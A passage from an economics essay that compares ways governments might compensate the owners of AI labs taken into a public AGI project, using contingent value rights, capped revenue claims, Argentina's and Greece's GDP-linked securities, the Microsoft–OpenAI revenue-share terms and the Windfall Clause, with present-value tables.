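A contingent value right, or CVR, turns such a promise into a security. Shareholders receive CVRs as part of the price, and a trustee can sue on behalf of them all, which would suit a company with as many owners as Anthropic. When Bristol-Myers Squibb bought the drug company Celgene in 2019, each Celgene share came with a CVR that would pay $9 if the FDA approved three drugs by set dates. The FDA approved one of them 36 days late, so the holders got nothing.

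The trustee says Bristol-Myers owes the rights holders $6.7 billion. In December 2025 a federal judge let the trustee pursue a claim that the company had acted in bad faith by taking the rights off the stock exchange, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers to Face $6.7 Billion Celgene Deal Payout Suit* (2025). Tying payment to future results lets parties who disagree about those results make a deal, but they may later dispute whether the buyer tried to achieve them.

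### Ten per cent for twenty years

Suppose the labs' owners receive 10 per cent of the project's revenue for twenty years, and that revenue is constant. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, their claim is worth about 9.8 times the yearly payment, where the multiple is (1 − 1/1.08²⁰) ÷ 0.08. The last column caps the present value of the owners' payments at the reference price of $3 trillion.

| Project revenue per year | Payment per year | Value without a cap | Value with a cap |
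|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $20 billion | $0.2 trillion | $0.2 trillion |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | $1.0 trillion | $1.0 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $500 billion | $4.9 trillion | $3.0 trillion |

In the best case, the cap leaves the project with $1.9 trillion that would otherwise go to the owners. Payments would stop after about eight and a half years. The wording would need to specify present value, because a cap of $3 trillion in undiscounted dollars would stop payments after six years, when the owners had received only about $2.3 trillion in present value.

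Even the generous version of the cap is a poor deal for the owners, because they can never receive more than the reference price and will receive much less unless revenue is very high. Without the cap, the claim would be worth $3 trillion only if revenue averaged about $3.1 trillion a year. Anthropic and OpenAI together now take in nearly $120 billion a year.

Without the cap, the claim is also worth far less than a full price. If the three revenue levels have chances of 40, 50 and 10 per cent, as in the earlier example, the uncapped claim is worth about $1.06 trillion. To raise that to $3 trillion, governments would have to give owners 28 per cent of revenue, slightly more than Damodaran's whole operating margin.

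A revenue claim is therefore more useful as a supplement to cash. On the same odds, $1.9 trillion in cash plus the uncapped 10 per cent claim would be worth roughly the reference price. The owners would receive about $2.1 trillion, $2.9 trillion or $6.8 trillion, depending on how well AI does. Governments would need to raise about a third less up front, and would lose less if AI did worse than expected.

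Assuming flat revenue is also an unrealistic simplification. If the project earned $120 billion a year for five years and $5 trillion a year after that, the uncapped claim would be worth a little under $3 trillion instead of $4.9 trillion. Owners who expect AGI to take a while should ask for a longer term, or for one that starts only when revenue passes some level.

### Free models and idle ones

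The project might earn little by choice. Governments could give models to schools and hospitals, sell access at cost, or keep a powerful system off the market because it looked dangerous. Any of these could be good for the public, but all would cut the former owners' income. In the $1 trillion case, a one-year halt to sales at the start would cost them about $93 billion in present value. Adding a year at the end of the term would reduce that loss to about $73 billion.

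Owners would presumably ask for protection against free use reducing their payments. The contract could count free use as if customers had paid a standard price, but then the project would owe money on revenue it never received, and would owe more the more it gave away. A guaranteed minimum payment is simpler and would work like a bond. Governments should likewise pay it from their own budgets.

Holders of the claim also gain from any sale, even one made at a loss, and a time limit gives them a reason to prefer earlier revenue. A holder whose claim expires in 2046 gets nothing from revenue in 2047, whereas a shareholder might be content to wait. A cap on the total would not remove this preference, and neither would a cap on project shares.

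### Argentina and the government that calculates its own bill

Governments would control the project's accounts and prices. They would probably also be among its largest customers, and could reduce the payments to owners by paying for their models through a grant that did not count as revenue. Argentina's growth-linked securities began sensibly but are a warning about this risk.

After defaulting on its debt in 2001, Argentina expected long-run growth of 3 per cent a year. Some creditors expected 4.5 or 5 per cent and thought the country could afford to pay them more. Picken (2023), the judge in *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another*, recounts that officials resolved this disagreement with a security that paid extra if the economy beat the government's forecast. The security paid out for any year in which the economy's size and growth both exceeded figures set in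 the contract. Each payment was based on 5 per cent of the excess output, and total payments were capped at 48 per cent of the security's face value.

For several years this worked. Argentina paid about $10 billion, and both sides accept that it owed nothing for 2009 and 2012, when growth was weak. Then its statistics office switched from measuring output in 1993 prices to 2004 prices, because the old data were out of date and the International Monetary Fund was pressing for better ones. On the new figures, the economy grew by 2.93 per cent in 2013, below the 3.22 per cent threshold implied by the contract's original table. The economy ministry had already budgeted for a payment, but decided that none was due.

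Under the contract, the ministry's calculations were binding unless it acted in bad faith or made an obvious mistake. Four investors sued in London and won in 2023. The judge, Picken, based his decision on the clause that adjusted the thresholds after a change in base prices, and declined to rule on whether officials acted in bad faith. An appeal court upheld the award of €1.3 billion, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *GDP coupon case*.

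Holders of related Argentine GDP-linked securities did worse in New York, where a judge rejected claims of more than $650 million in 2024, according to Sullivan & Cromwell, Argentina's lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *Argentina Fails to Stop Suit Over GDP-Linked Securities Payments* (2025) reports that she let a trustee proceed with a suit over at least $5 billion the following year.

By March 2026 the London judgment in the investors' favour was final but still largely unpaid, with about €1.6 billion outstanding, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Statement from the Holders of Argentine EUR-denominated GDP Warrants* (2026). The investors had also made a new claim for €1.58 billion covering three later years. They say that Argentina's latest output data for 2013 start 12.5 per cent below the level the court had found. Their account of the data deserves some caution because they are a party to the dispute,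 which is now in its second decade.

An AI project could avoid some of these problems with a contract that defined revenue in detail, named an outside auditor and sent disputes to a tribunal that no member government controlled. But the contract couldn't cover every future change. A statistical change that economists regarded as routine disrupted Argentina's formula, and the AI business changes much faster than national accounts do.

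Greece had the right to buy back its growth-linked securities at a price set by a formula, and in 2026 an English court upheld its use of that right (Cleary Gottlieb's *Greece Secures Landmark Ruling in €62 Billion GDP-Linked Securities Case*). Governments that pay owners with claims on future revenue might want the same right. Owners should then expect governments to use it just before large payments begin, unless the formula makes that costly.

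### Later governments

Argentina has a long record of default, so its behaviour is a poor guide to what Germany would do. But even a reliable borrower might resent this debt. In the best case, the project would send $500 billion a year to people who had sold their companies a decade earlier, perhaps while AGI was putting voters out of work. A later parliament could refuse to pay, or make the payments but tax them at 90 per cent.

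American courts offer incomplete protection. In 1933 Congress cancelled the government's promise to repay its bonds in gold dollars. The Supreme Court held in *Perry v. United States* (1935) that Congress had no power to break that promise, but awarded the bondholder nothing extra because he had not shown any loss. A treaty organisation might be even harder to sue, since these organisations usually have immunity in national courts.

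Investors would allow for all this in the price. If they discounted the payments at 12 per cent instead of 8, the claim would lose almost a quarter of its value. A court would probably count only that lower value, as it would with low-interest bonds. A cap might make the claim more valuable in one respect, because later governments are more likely to pay a bill that voters can tolerate.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and the meaning of AGI

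A milestone payment for AGI requires someone to decide when AGI has been achieved, though it seems the most direct way to settle a disagreement about AGI. Microsoft and OpenAI tried to write this kind of milestone into a contract and gave up.

Microsoft's original partnership with OpenAI entitled it to 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, according to Muppidi, Holmes and Palazzolo in *OpenAI to Gain $50 Billion From Cutting Revenue Share with Microsoft, Partners*. Under terms agreed in October 2025, the payments were to continue until an independent panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI. That gave OpenAI a reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it. The companies dropped the condition six months later. Microsoft (2026) says the payments now continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap.

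OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to a source who spoke to CNBC (Quartz, 2026). Total payments are reportedly capped at $38 billion, though Reuters could not verify that figure (*OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports*, 2026). At 20%, OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion implies payments of about $8 billion a year, so even modest growth would bring the total to $38 billion before the end of 2030.

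OpenAI had told shareholders beforehand that the percentage of revenue it paid Microsoft would fall. The percentage stayed the same, but the cap on payments had a similar effect. Microsoft agreed to the cap while it was still OpenAI's main cloud supplier and one of its largest owners, and in return it no longer has to share its own revenue with OpenAI. Former owners who had already handed over their labs would have much less to bargain with if governments asked to renegotiate.

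Outsiders can't easily check how much Microsoft receives from its revenue share. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, a figure that combines the revenue share with other business between the two companies. A project that bought OpenAI's shares would also inherit this agreement, so OpenAI would pay Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue before paying the other owners under any new claim.

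If governments were paying, the incentives around an AGI milestone would reverse. The owners would want to declare AGI early, and the governments would want to delay declaring it. The project might also build AGI and never release it, leaving the governments owing a huge sum for something that earned nothing. A revenue threshold would be easier to verify, but with a fixed sum at any threshold, owners could lose the whole payment after a narrow miss, as Celgene's shareholders did over 36 days. A payment that rises gradually with revenue avoids these problems and, as Microsoft's current terms show, does not need a definition of AGI.

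### The Windfall Clause

A revenue claim sends money from a public project to private owners. It is easy to confuse with the Windfall Clause, which sends money in the opposite direction. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that an AI company promise in advance to give the public part of its profits if they ever become extremely large compared with the world economy.

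Under one illustrative scale in the proposal, a company would give away none of its profits below 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of the part between 0.1 and 1 per cent, and 20 per cent of the part between 1 and 10 per cent. With world output at about $120 trillion, a company with profits of $2.4 trillion would give away roughly $250 billion a year. A lab that had signed such a clause should be cheaper to buy, because its owners would already have given up some of the profits they were asking governments to pay for. The clause would make little difference if AI disappointed, since it would never take effect.

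### Four ways to pay, three outcomes

The table below assumes that the labs turn out to be worth $0.6 trillion, $3 trillion or $10 trillion, and that the project earns $200 billion, $1 trillion or $5 trillion a year respectively. These pairings are rough. The shares are the 75 per cent stake from the earlier exchange, in which governments add $1 trillion of their own. The bonds pay a fixed 4.5 per cent for twenty years. Revenue claims cost the public least in the two worse outcomes, which is why owners would be unlikely to accept them as their only payment.

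| Form of payment | Owners receive if AI disappoints | Owners receive from a strong business | Owners receive if AGI arrives | What the public pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $3 trillion | $3 trillion | $3 trillion | $3 trillion at the start in every outcome |
| Bonds | $3 trillion | $3 trillion | $3 trillion if sold at once; about $1.7 trillion if kept for five years and rates reach 10% | $135 billion a year, then $3 trillion, in every outcome |
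| Project shares | $1.2 trillion | $3 trillion | $8.25 trillion | No cash to owners, but 75% of the project's value in every outcome |
| Revenue claim, no cap | $0.2 trillion | $1 trillion | $4.9 trillion | $20 billion, $100 billion or $500 billion a year for 20 years |
| Revenue claim, capped at $3 trillion | $0.2 trillion | $1 trillion | $3 trillion | The same yearly sums, but for only about 8.5 years if AGI arrives |
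| $1.9 trillion in cash plus the uncapped claim | $2.1 trillion | $2.9 trillion | $6.8 trillion | $1.9 trillion at the start, then the same yearly sums for 20 years |
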